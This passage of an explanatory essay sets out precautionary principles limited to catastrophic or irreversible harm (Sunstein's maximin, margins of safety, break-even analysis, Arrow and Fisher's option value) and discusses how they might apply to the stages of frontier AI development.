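# Precautionary principles limited to catastrophic or irreversible harm, and what they imply for frontier AI

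## Strong precaution and the reasons for narrowing it

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should act against a possible serious harm before science has settled whether it will occur. As a rule for governments, it grew out of environmental policy. Germany based its environmental policy on a precursor, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein identified variations on the principle in at least fourteen international documents. Much of its appeal comes from past failures to act, and asbestos is a standard example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded the danger while proof of a link with lung disease was missing, and when researchers established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

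The precautionary principle has no agreed wording, and its versions differ enough to lead to opposite decisions. The strictest would prohibit any activity that might cause serious harm. Critics object that this would prohibit everything, including precautions, and several philosophers and lawyers have responded by limiting the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is an obvious candidate for this narrower rule because some of the people who build these models think they could cause harm on that scale, and there is no agreed estimate of how likely that is.

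### Weak and strong precaution

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the usual example of weak precaution. Where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle rules out one excuse for delaying such measures but leaves open what a state has to do. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), the philosophers Derek Turner and Lauren Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies with a rule of this form, as long as they never use scientific uncertainty as their defense.

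Two years after Rio, the first European Seas at Risk conference adopted a declaration at the other extreme. In the passage Sunstein quotes, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it if the worst case is serious enough. The delegates attached no condition about the cost of stopping. The general rule behind that passage, strong precaution, is that a possible serious harm is enough to stop an activity, whatever the cost, until someone shows it to be safe. To keep the rule from being absurd, Sunstein adds that the danger must have some scientific plausibility, so one person's alarm is not enough. Once a danger meets that low bar, the rule creates something like a presumption in favour of stringent controls.

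Critics argue that weak precaution is true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong precaution is incoherent. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*.

The triviality charge is only partly right. Sunstein regards weak precaution as a truism but thinks it has a use, because people sometimes demand certainty. In a survey from the late 1990s, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real. Steel gives weak precaution a larger role, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as a constraint on methods of deciding. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, and an agency that insists on it where none exist will do nothing, so weak precaution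 rules that method out in such cases. It still offers little guidance for an actual choice, because Principle 15 is limited to cost-effective measures, and it is hard to judge whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how likely the harm is.

### The paralysis objection

Sunstein argues that strong precaution is incoherent because it leads to no decision, rather than to bad ones. Regulation, inaction and every step in between carry some risk of serious harm, so a rule against running such risks forbids all of them.

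*The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) uses the insecticide DDT as an example. It argues that a ban is probably justified in wealthy countries but likely to do harm in some poor countries, where DDT is the cheapest and most effective defence against malaria. In those poor countries, strong precaution would forbid spraying because it might seriously damage wildlife and human health, but it would also forbid a ban because ending spraying might let malaria kill people. Allowing some spraying would be forbidden too, since it carries some of both risks.

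Sunstein describes three ways a precaution can itself be dangerous. It can deprive people of benefits. Long testing of a new medicine, for example, protects patients from side effects but also keeps the medicine from people it would have saved. A precaution can also push people towards a substitute with its own risks. A country that gives up nuclear power, for instance, is likely to burn more coal. Finally, a precaution costs money, which can harm health because richer people tend to be healthier.

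Sunstein illustrates the cost argument with figures for arsenic in American drinking water. With the limit at 50 parts per billion, the worst-case estimate was over 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Researchers who study the link between income and health have estimated that one statistical death results from every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory spending. At those rates, the stricter limit would itself cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that more expensive tap water would lead households to use private wells with high levels of contamination. Sunstein endorses none of these estimates, and the link between spending and mortality is disputed. His argument requires only that reasonable people believe in the link, because strong precaution treats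 any plausible danger as a reason to stop.

Someone allowed to weigh these numbers could reach a decision about arsenic. Over 100 deaths is far more than 29, but six is fewer than 13, so the decision would depend on which estimates are better. Strong precaution does not allow that comparison, which is why it leads to paralysis.

People who invoke the principle still reach decisions in practice. Sunstein argues that they can do so because they consider only some of the risks. They give more weight to losses relative to the status quo than to forgone gains and focus on vivid dangers at the expense of dull ones. Many also assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human intervention.

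Defenders of precaution answer that he has attacked a straw man, because the objection assumes that every risk, however small, triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the work of Alan Randall, finds both assumptions doubtful. Most official wordings refer to severe dangers, and in historical cases such as asbestos, the harms from regulating and from not regulating differed greatly. The reply seems right, but it defends only principles that set some threshold and compare the harms on each side, and accepting those two requirements means giving up strong precaution.

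A threshold of evidence is not enough by itself, either. A common proposal is to apply the principle only when the evidence for a danger passes some fixed level. Steel objects that the evidence for the precaution's side effects may pass the same level, and then the contradiction returns. DDT fits his objection well, since it helps control malaria and nobody doubts that malaria kills.

### Three places to narrow a principle

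The philosopher Neil Manson worked out a general form for precautionary principles that shows where one can be narrowed. According to Turner and Hartzell's summary of his 2002 paper, every precautionary principle has three parts. The harm condition (Manson's term is "damage condition") specifies the kind of harm, and the knowledge condition specifies how much anyone must know about the link between the activity and the harm. The third part is the remedy, which follows if an activity meets both conditions. The table sets out the two texts above in this form, along with the statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up at the Wingspread conference in 1998.

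| Text | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage | Full scientific certainty is lacking | No postponing of cost-effective measures on that ground |
| Wingspread | Any threat to human health or the environment | Some causes and effects are not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |
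| Seas at Risk | A worst case that is "serious enough" | A small doubt about safety | The activity stops |

Tightening the harm condition, from any harm to serious harm and then to catastrophe, is not enough on its own. The Seas at Risk declaration, in the last row, already has a severity threshold, yet it is the model of strong precaution because a small doubt is enough to trigger it and the only remedy is a halt. Raising the threshold to catastrophe does not help if a bare possibility still satisfies the knowledge condition, since, as Manson objected, it is always possible that the precaution will also lead to a catastrophe.

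The knowledge condition can also be tightened so that only threats with some evidence behind them count. But Turner and Hartzell point out that if the standard of evidence is too high, the principle no longer applies to cases of scientific uncertainty, which are the cases it was meant for.

The remaining element, the remedy, can vary more than the word "precaution" suggests. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose scheme Sunstein reproduces, distinguished four strengths of precaution. The mildest holds only that uncertainty must not preclude regulation. The second keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm, which builds in a margin of safety. The third requires the best available technology, and the strongest prohibits the activity until its proponents show that it presents no appreciable risk. Turner and Hartzell sort measures by what they do: abstain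 from the activity, make the harm less likely, reduce its size, or prepare to repair the damage afterwards. Preparing to repair the damage is mostly useless if the harm is irreversible.

A narrowed precautionary principle applies only to catastrophic or irreversible harm, usually under uncertainty. Most proposals for one also change the required response. Sunstein criticizes strong precaution but has proposed a narrowed principle for catastrophic harm.

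### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and maximin

"Uncertainty" has a technical meaning in this literature. Decision theorists speak of risk when a person can list the possible outcomes of a choice and give each a probability, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, often called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, the person can list the outcomes but has no meaningful probabilities for them. Under ignorance, even the list is incomplete. For example, a new chemical may have an effect that nobody has thought of. The standard advice under risk is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total, but this method can't be used without probabilities.

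One rule that does without them is maximin: compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It only requires that a person can rank the outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Option 2 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

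Maximin selects Option 1 because its worst outcome is 6, compared with 5 for Option 2. This seems far too cautious. Option 2 is only slightly worse in Scenario B and more than twice as good in Scenario A. If Scenario A had a probability of 99%, the expected values would be 6.99 for Option 1 and 14.9 for Option 2. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares how far each option could fall short of the best choice for the scenario that occurs. The largest shortfall is 8 for Option 1 and 1 for Option 2, so minimax regret selects Option 2. Few people defend maximin as a rule for all decisions.

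If the 5 is changed to −1,000, however, maximin still selects Option 1, and minimax regret now does too, because the largest shortfall for Option 2 has grown to 1,006. Expected value also favours Option 1 if the probability of Scenario B is above roughly 0.8%, and Option 2 if it is lower. Someone who knows that the probability is 5%, or 0.01%, can therefore choose without a precautionary principle. The narrowed principles are meant for people who cannot tell whether the probability is above or below 0.8%, and so cannot use expected value.

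### The stages of a frontier model's life

The question "should this activity stop?" is hard to apply to an AI model, because developing one involves several activities that pose different risks.

The first is pretraining. A developer takes a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and uses computers to adjust them until the network is good at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. This takes weeks or months in a data centre. At this stage the model predicts text and does not operate anything.

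Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer gives the model tasks, such as repairing a program, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In much of this work, the model now runs code, searches files or uses a browser, normally inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from outside systems. So a model can already act on computers while it is still in training. Frontier training covers both pretraining and this later phase, for models at or beyond the current limit of general capability.

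The developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, also test the model for dangerous abilities, for instance in hacking or biology, and check whether its safeguards work. Testing overlaps with training, since developers test intermediate versions of the model.

Deployment means putting the trained model to use, and it takes three forms. In internal use, the developer's own employees work with the model, often before anyone outside has access, and some of that work goes into building the next model. In a hosted release, customers send requests to servers that the developer controls. The developer keeps the weights and can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

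Strong precaution would stop this sequence before pretraining began, because nobody can show in advance that a frontier model will be safe. If Sunstein is right, it would also rule out stopping, because people might die whom the model could have helped to save. A narrowed principle has to be applied to each stage separately, to determine whether that stage could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, either directly or by making a later stage possible. Such a principle might cover pretraining itself, reinforcement learning with tools, or only some of the ways developers use a finished model.

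## Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm

Sunstein rejects strong precaution but thinks the worst dangers deserve more attention than governments usually give them. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed two narrower principles to replace strong precaution. Under the irreversible-harm principle, regulators should pay for the ability to prevent a harm later. Under the catastrophic-harm principle, they should take special precautions against very bad worst cases, even when the probability is low or unknown.

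Sunstein gave three reasons for the catastrophic-harm principle, which he also defended on its own in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). People sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters. Politicians delay precautions without good reason because the costs are immediate and the benefits may not arrive for decades. And some dangers have no known probability, so nobody can assess them with a standard calculation. The first two reasons concern mistakes that a regulator could avoid by calculating well and acting promptly, so only the third is a reason to decide in a different way.

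The principle comes in three grades of increasing strength:

| Grade | When it applies | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The probability is known, though it may be tiny | Pays for precautions up to the value of the expected loss |
| Premium | The probability is known, and the disaster would cause further losses throughout society | Pays more than the expected loss |
| Maximin | Nobody can assign a probability | Removes the worst of the worst cases, if the cost is tolerable |

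### Expected value and the premium

A one-in-a-million chance of an event that would kill 200 million people is equivalent, in expected deaths, to a danger that is certain to kill 200. If each life is valued at $6 million, it would be worth spending up to $1.2 billion to remove the risk, even though the long odds make it tempting to ignore.

The $6 million figure comes from economists' studies of how much extra pay people receive for dangerous work, as Sunstein explains in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (2005). If workers who face a one-in-10,000 chance of death each year earn an extra $600 for it, then 10,000 of them earn an extra $6 million in total, and on average one of them dies. The Environmental Protection Agency used a figure of about $6.1 million. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, whose criticism of cost-benefit analysis Sunstein was reviewing, objected that workers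 often know little about the dangers they face and may have no better job available.

By this method, an unlikely danger matters as much as a likely one if its harm is large enough to compensate. Sunstein gave a smaller example in his book *Worst-Case Scenarios*, quoted in City Journal's review: a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths deserves no less attention than a 50% chance of 200. Both come to 100 expected deaths. The reviewer replied that 10,000 deaths, from a terrorist attack for instance, would also affect the public's psychology much more strongly.

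That reply is close to Sunstein's own argument for a premium. A catastrophe causes secondary losses beyond the immediate deaths. If 200 people die in separate accidents, the hospitals, farms and courts around them keep working, but if 200 million die at once, many of the survivors will lose the institutions they depend on, and some will die as a result. The wage studies cannot measure these losses, because a worker who accepts $600 for a small personal risk is not setting a price on the collapse of the country. So Sunstein would allow a regulator to spend more than $1.2 billion in the example above.

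It is hard to say how much more. A regulator who could estimate the secondary losses should include them in the expected value. If they were half as large as the direct losses, for example, they would raise that figure to $1.8 billion, but this would still be cost-benefit analysis with a fuller list of costs. The premium adds something to that analysis only when the regulator believes the secondary losses are large but cannot measure them.

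Both grades also depend heavily on the probability. If the chance is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the expected loss rises from $1.2 billion to $12 billion. If the chance is one in 10 million, it falls to $120 million. For an event that has never happened, few people could confidently say which probability is right. The American judge Richard Posner faced this difficulty when he tried to apply cost-benefit analysis to such disasters in *Catastrophe* (2004). He acknowledged that his figures for the danger from particle accelerators were partly arbitrary.

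### Maximin without probabilities

Sunstein drew the maximin version of his principle from his reading of Posner. Posner had not spelled out a principle, but Sunstein thought Posner's treatment of catastrophic risks suggested a narrower, more appealing version of the precautionary principle, which he called the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. He wrote that when citizens face catastrophic dangers to which nobody can assign probabilities, regulators "might well do best to follow maximin".

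In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein made the Anti-Catastrophe Principle part of a larger programme that also included close attention to costs and benefits and a policy of steering people towards better choices without removing their freedom to choose. The principle was an exception for the most serious dangers, and cost-benefit analysis applied to the rest. It covered only dangers to which no probability could be assigned, so it was narrower than the catastrophic-harm principle of 2006, in which Sunstein added the two grades that apply when the probability is known.

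Another way to decide without probabilities, besides maximin, is to treat every outcome as equally likely, which is called the principle of insufficient reason, and then calculate expected values as usual. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary, because someone with no reason to think one outcome more likely than another also has no reason to think them equally likely. He reports some survey evidence that people follow the rule, but does not regard that as a defence of it.

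The best-known objection to maximin came from economists responding to the philosopher John Rawls, who had used it to argue for principles of justice that protect the worst-off. Richard Musgrave answered that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would choose by maximin, because anyone else would accept a slightly lower minimum for a chance of much larger gains. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken because it depends on the person knowing the odds, or at least acting on a private estimate of them, and refusing a good bet, whereas under uncertainty there are no odds to go on.

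He concedes that the objection has some force under bounded uncertainty, where people know the range the probability falls in but know nothing about where in that range it lies. Suppose the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%. Maximin would still require regulators to eliminate the danger whatever it cost, even though 0.05% is a small chance.

Musgrave's complaint can also be stated without probabilities. Maximin considers only the worst outcome, so it would give up even a huge gain to improve that outcome slightly. Sunstein accepts that this would be unreasonable, and he does not recommend maximin without checking how much would be given up.

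### What is lost by removing the worst case

The check consists of two questions: how much worse is the worst case than the other bad outcomes, and what do people lose by removing it? A regulator may be able to answer both without knowing how likely any outcome is. But the regulator needs a rough idea of how much worse some outcomes are than others, not just the ranking that is enough for maximin.

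Sunstein illustrates the test with two options. The first has a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5. The second has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Under maximin, one would choose the first, because −5 is better than −6. That is a poor choice if people would barely notice the difference between −5 and −6, while 15 is far better than 10. Maximin becomes much more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death.

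Some algebra shows why the gaps matter, if the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth and the worst outcome is equally likely under both options. Call that probability *q*. Choosing the first option gives up 5 in the good case and saves 1 in the bad case, so it has the higher expected value only if *q* is greater than 5(1 − *q*), which means that *q* must exceed 5/6, or about 83%. More generally, a precaution that gives up *G* in the good case and saves *L* in the bad case is worth taking when

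*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the −6 becomes −1,000, *G* is still 5 but *L* rises to 995, and the break-even probability falls to 0.5%. The test's first question is about the size of *L*, and its second is about the size of *G*. Even if nobody knows how likely the disaster is, *L* and *G* determine how likely it would have to be for the precaution to make sense.

This also exposes a weakness in the test, which seems to rely on a little knowledge of probability and so to fit wide but bounded uncertainty better than complete uncertainty. If *q* could be anything, it would be no easier to judge whether it exceeded 83% than whether it exceeded 0.5%. The test is persuasive because most people feel able to say that a disaster is probably less than 83% likely, while they may have no idea whether it is more or less likely than 0.5%.

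Without the test, maximin can lead to very bad policy. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin requires the ban, but by the formula above, a ban would be worthwhile only if the loss were more than 99.5% likely. In cases like this, where the downsides are roughly equal and one option has an immeasurably better upside, Sunstein would consider the opposite rule, maximax, which selects the option with the best possible outcome.

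Sunstein used climate change to show that the test can lead to different conclusions about the same danger, depending on the cost of preventing it. If each nation could remove the worst case by paying $10 million, the world would spend about $2 billion in total, and it would be foolish not to pay, whatever the probability. If removing the worst case would cut living standards in half, the answer is much less clear. A cut that large would itself be a disaster for people who are already poor.

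Following maximin also costs more as the number of dangers grows. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 possible catastrophes with no known probability. It faces as many hazards that would be bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, with known probabilities between 1% and 90%. The society can eliminate any one of these dangers at a high price. Under maximin, it would spend its money on the possible catastrophes. After paying to eliminate even one, it might have nothing left for the others, including hazards that are 90% likely to happen. Following the rule could leave the society in real poverty.

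In Sunstein's example, the cost of eliminating any single hazard is high but not disastrous. A regulator who applied the cost test to one hazard at a time might therefore approve every precaution and ruin the society. If each precaution cost 2% of national income, fifty of them would consume all of it. The regulator has to apply the test to all the hazards together, which means ranking dangers whose probabilities are unknown. Sunstein's two questions help with that ranking only where the worst cases differ in size.

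The example counts against using maximin for every danger, but Sunstein still wants special protection against the worst outcomes. He finds indirect support in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose a rule for distributing goods. Most rejected both the rule that maximises the average and Rawls's rule, which permits inequality only if it helps the worst-off. They preferred to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. Sunstein thinks a sensible society would treat risk similarly, weighing costs as usual above some floor. The analogy is loose because the participants were choosing how to divide goods, not facing dangers of unknown probability. Sunstein accepts that people's intuitions may be weak evidence of what rationality requires.

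### Four qualifications and the margin of safety

Sunstein attached four qualifications to the catastrophic-harm principle. One is that regulators must consider the full range of risks, including any that the precaution creates. This is meant to protect the principle from the paralysis objection, because regulators must include a precaution's own worst case in the comparison if it might cause a second catastrophe. Another is that they must look for cost-effective measures. If two policies remove the same danger, the possibility of catastrophe is no reason to choose the more expensive one.

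It also matters who pays for a precaution and whom it protects. Sunstein had already argued that this can outweigh a simple total of costs and benefits. In one of his examples, a rule on drinking water costs $100 per person, but the people it protects are willing to pay only $80 for it, so it fails a cost-benefit test. However, they pay only $70 of the cost, which leaves them $10 better off, and water companies or their employees pay the other $30. If the people protected are poor and those who pay the $30 are rich, the rule may still be justified. The same reasoning would count against a precaution that protected wealthy countries at the expense of poor ones.

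The last qualification is that cost matters in itself. Even the least expensive way of removing a danger, with its costs shared fairly, may be too expensive. Accepting this means giving up the view that avoiding the worst case takes priority over everything else. The principle still provides a strong reason for precaution, but a high enough cost can outweigh it.

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposed margins of safety for risks that could not cause a catastrophe but still give special reasons for concern. A margin of safety is protection beyond what the best estimate of the danger requires, in case the estimate is wrong. Engineers, for example, build bridges to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. The American Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set national air quality standards that protect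 public health with "an adequate margin of safety".

The arsenic rule shows how a safety margin can change a decision. The agency estimated that the stricter limit would prevent about 25 early deaths a year and roughly as many non-fatal cancers. According to Sunstein, the same evidence could have supported any figure from 6 to 110 deaths. At $6 million a life, and leaving out the non-fatal cases, preventing 25 deaths is worth $150 million a year, less than the rule's annual cost of over $200 million. The benefit would be $36 million for six deaths and $660 million for 110, so a regulator who wanted to protect against the upper end of the range would adopt the rule. That regulator would risk spending over $200 million a year to save six people.

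The word "adequate" does not specify how large the margin of safety should be. Sunstein's reasoning about maximin suggests that the margin should grow with the harm that an underestimate would allow and shrink as extra protection becomes more expensive. Unlike maximin, a margin of safety can vary by degrees. It can also apply to how people carry out an activity, so regulators do not have to choose between allowing the activity and banning it.

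America Magazine's review of *Laws of Fear* objected that the Anti-Catastrophe Principle limits precaution to pollution that might be catastrophic. The reviewer cited more than 60,000 deaths a year in the United States from industrial toxins. These deaths are spread over many substances and places, so there may be no single source that counts as a catastrophe. The criticism is fair if the principle is taken alone, but it is weaker against Sunstein's whole scheme, which still subjects ordinary pollution to cost-benefit analysis and can add a margin of safety. How well the scheme answers the objection depends largely on how generous regulators make that margin.

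### Restatements from 2020 to 2024

Sunstein became more critical of maximin after 2005. That year, he called it "an appealing decision rule whenever uncertainty is present", though he considered it particularly important for extremely bad outcomes. In the abstract of his November 2019 draft of *Maximin*, he wrote that the rule is, in general, "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. In the abstract published in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* (2020), he softened this to "not a good idea" and added pandemics to climate change and new technologies as cases where regulators might be drawn to maximin.

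Sunstein still thought maximin attractive under four conditions. In the first two, the worst case is either very bad and not improbable, or so bad that even a tiny probability produces a large expected loss. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already support removing the worst case under these conditions, so maximin is only a shorter route to the same answer. The third condition is uncertainty. The fourth, which is not one of the 2006 grades, is a probability distribution with a "fat tail", in which extreme outcomes are more probable than usual. Someone who judged such a danger only by its ordinary outcomes would underestimate how often the worst ones occur. For uncertainty and fat tails, Sunstein warns of difficulty when removing the danger would be very expensive or would eliminate very large gains.

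*Averting Catastrophe*, published the next year, uses COVID-19 and climate change as its leading examples and puts more weight on the case for maximin. According to the book's description, Sunstein (2021) argues that the rule may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. The book differs from *Maximin* mostly in emphasis, since he had always limited his support for the rule to cases of this kind.

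In his 2024 article, Sunstein gives regulators a method for bounded uncertainty that does not involve maximin. They use break-even analysis to check whether a policy would be worthwhile across the whole range of possible results. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, banning a new technology would be a mistake if its costs are $500 million and its benefits lie between $600 million and $500 billion.

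Break-even analysis fails when the ranges of possible costs and benefits overlap too much. Suppose a technology's costs could be anything from zero to $900 billion, or far more if they include human extinction, and its benefits anything from zero to $2 trillion. If nobody can assign probabilities to the costs or benefits, no policy is best across the whole range. Sunstein thinks regulators rarely face uncertainty this deep but that some real cases come close, and he repeatedly uses artificial intelligence as a possible example.

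Such a technology also raises what he calls the problem of "miracles", in which an uncertain chance of enormous benefit may mirror the uncertain chance of catastrophe. Someone who demands precautions against a catastrophe of unknown probability has to explain why an equally unknown chance of a wonderful outcome does not count against those precautions. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

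Miracles and catastrophes may not be exactly symmetrical. A catastrophe would bring the secondary losses that justified the premium, and people usually suffer more from losing everything they have than they would gain from doubling it. Also, if a precaution only delays a miracle, people lose the benefit for the years of delay, whereas extinction is permanent. Delay still harms some people, such as patients who die before a cure arrives, and a precaution could in principle prevent the benefit altogether. The possibility of a miracle is therefore a stronger argument against abandoning a technology than against slowing it down or restricting some of its uses.

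Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one policy's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following maximin does not cause extremely significant losses. An AI system that might cause extinction and might also cure many diseases would meet the first condition but could easily fail the other two. He says people have to exercise judgement in such cases, and nothing in decision theory can determine what they should conclude. In a note to the article, he describes its final paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

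Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he names AI along with pandemics and climate change. If people end up taking too many precautions, he adds, "so be it". His position is still narrower than strong precaution, because it applies only when the danger is catastrophic and waiting is unwise. He does not specify which protective measures AI would require, or whether they should apply to building a model or to using one.

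## The principle for irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Sunstein's other principle, the irreversible-harm principle, concerns when it is imprudent to wait and learn. It applies when regulators face an irreversible loss but do not know how large or likely it is or when it would come. Under it, they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent the loss while knowledge improves. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, compares this payment to buying a financial option.

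An option gives its owner the right to act without an obligation to do so. For example, an investor might buy land with gold deposits that are too expensive to mine now so that she can mine them if the cost falls. The purchase can be sensible even if she never mines the gold. Option value is the value of keeping such a choice open until better information arrives. A regulator can keep an option open by accepting delay or inconvenience, as well as by spending money.

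### The redwood forest

Economists developed this argument in the 1970s to explain what ordinary cost-benefit analysis missed about nature. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined authorities deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. The authorities can preserve the forest now and still log it later, but once they log it, they cannot get it back on any useful timescale. So if they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, preserving it lets them act on what they learn.

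Comparing only the expected benefits of logging and preservation leaves out this difference. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should subtract something from the expected benefits of logging to reflect "the loss of options it entails". An efficient policy would then generally restrict logging somewhat. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

Fisher later listed three conditions under which a reversible choice has this extra value: future costs and benefits are uncertain, time may reduce the uncertainty, and at least one choice is irreversible. "Uncertainty" is broader here than in Knight's sense, since the argument also works when the probabilities are known. The second condition is the main difference from maximin, which someone could follow even if nobody would ever learn more about the danger.

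### A worked example

Suppose a project brings a gain of 10 but, with probability *p*, also causes an irreversible harm of 100. Waiting a year reduces the gain to 9 and reveals whether the project is harmful. Going ahead now is worth 10 − 100*p* on average. After a year, the developer would go ahead only if the project turned out to be harmless, so waiting is worth 9(1 − *p*).

| Probability of harm | Go ahead now | Wait, then decide | Abandon |
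|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5 | 8.96 | 0 |
| 2% | 8 | 8.82 | 0 |
| 8% | 2 | 8.28 | 0 |
| 30% | −20 | 6.3 | 0 |

At an 8% probability of harm, the project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because its expected value is 2, but waiting has an expected value of 8.28. Compared with proceeding now, waiting reduces the gain by 1 if the project is harmless and avoids a net loss of 90 if it is harmful, so it is the better choice whenever *p* exceeds 1/91, or about 1.1%. Experts whose estimates of *p* range from 2% to 30% could therefore all agree to wait.

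Abandoning the project for good requires much stronger evidence. Doing so gives up the full gain of 10 to avoid the same net loss of 90, so it is better than going ahead now only if *p* exceeds 10%. Waiting also beats abandoning the project at every probability below 100%, because the project may turn out to be safe. Option value is therefore a reason to avoid giving up too early as well as starting too early. Because these comparisons use expected values, the argument does not assume that anyone is especially averse to risk.

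If the developer learns nothing by waiting, waiting has no advantage. The developer faces the same choice a year later, with a gain of 9 instead of 10. A pause in AI development would likewise have option value only if someone learned something useful from it.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the year is not certain to settle the question. Suppose the developer will either settle it or learn nothing. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of settling it is above about 14% when *p* = 8%, or above about 55% when *p* = 2%. The less likely the harm, the higher that chance must be.

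The case for waiting also requires the harm to be irreversible. If someone could repair the harm completely for 5, the project would be worth doing even if it turned out to be harmful. Nothing the developer could learn by waiting would change the decision, so at *p* = 8%, going ahead now would be worth 9.6 and waiting only 8.6.

The example is a choice between going ahead and not going ahead, the kind of case where the original result is most secure. When people can choose how much to invest and the benefits do not rise in proportion to the investment, the prospect of learning does not always favour the more flexible choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the irreversibility effect still holds more widely than economists generally recognise. But it fails if people are very unwilling to move consumption from one period to another.

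### Two meanings of irreversibility

Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, treated clear-cutting a redwood forest as the loss of a whole environment. Fisher (2000) writes in *Reflections on Irreversibility* that economists responded to his work with John Krutilla in two contradictory ways. Some replied that everything is irreversible because time does not run backwards, while others replied that nothing is, because enough money and skill can restore a damaged environment, or people can find something else to enjoy.

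Fisher answered with the example of a dam. Demolishing it does not bring back the valley, because sediment has built up behind it and the banks of the reservoir may have collapsed. Even a skilful restoration may not satisfy people who value an authentic landscape, just as a copy of a painting may not satisfy people who value the original. Burning a deposit of fuel is also irreversible, but other fuels can generate the same electricity, whereas the Grand Canyon has no good substitute. Irreversibility therefore matters most when restoration is impractical and substitutes are poor. Fisher added that an irreversible decision can still be right, because its benefits may outweigh what it destroys.

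People usually call a harm irreversible when it is a grave and lasting loss. Permanence alone is not enough, as Sunstein illustrates with the loss of a wisdom tooth. A tiny permanent change in the world's temperature would not justify expensive precautions either, if it did little or no harm. He says irreversibility in this sense works as "a kind of amplifier" that makes a serious harm more serious. When American courts decide whether to halt an activity before a trial, they similarly consider whether the harm would be serious as well as irreparable.

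Irreversible harm may be serious partly because something unique is lost. Most people do not think a species of tiger is interchangeable with the money they would pay to save it. Sunstein accepts that they still make trade-offs and will pay only so much to protect it. The uniqueness of a loss is therefore a reason to take it seriously, but a regulator cannot tell from it how much to spend.

Economists who study options, by contrast, usually call a decision irreversible when its cost is sunk, meaning that nobody can recover it. Money spent on advertising is sunk. The cost of an office computer is partly sunk, because its owner can resell it only for much less than the purchase price. A sunk cost does not have to be grave, or even a mistake. It matters because whoever incurs it gives up the chance to wait for information that might have changed the decision.

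These two meanings of irreversibility can lead to different policies. Concern about grave and lasting losses almost always favours precaution, but concern about sunk costs can count against it, because precautions often require investments that nobody can recover.

### Acting first or learning first

Option value can support either side of what Sunstein calls the choice between "act, then learn" and "wait and learn". In the redwood case, waiting is the precaution, because the harm would come from a new decision to log. The harm from greenhouse gases is already building up, so waiting postpones the precaution.

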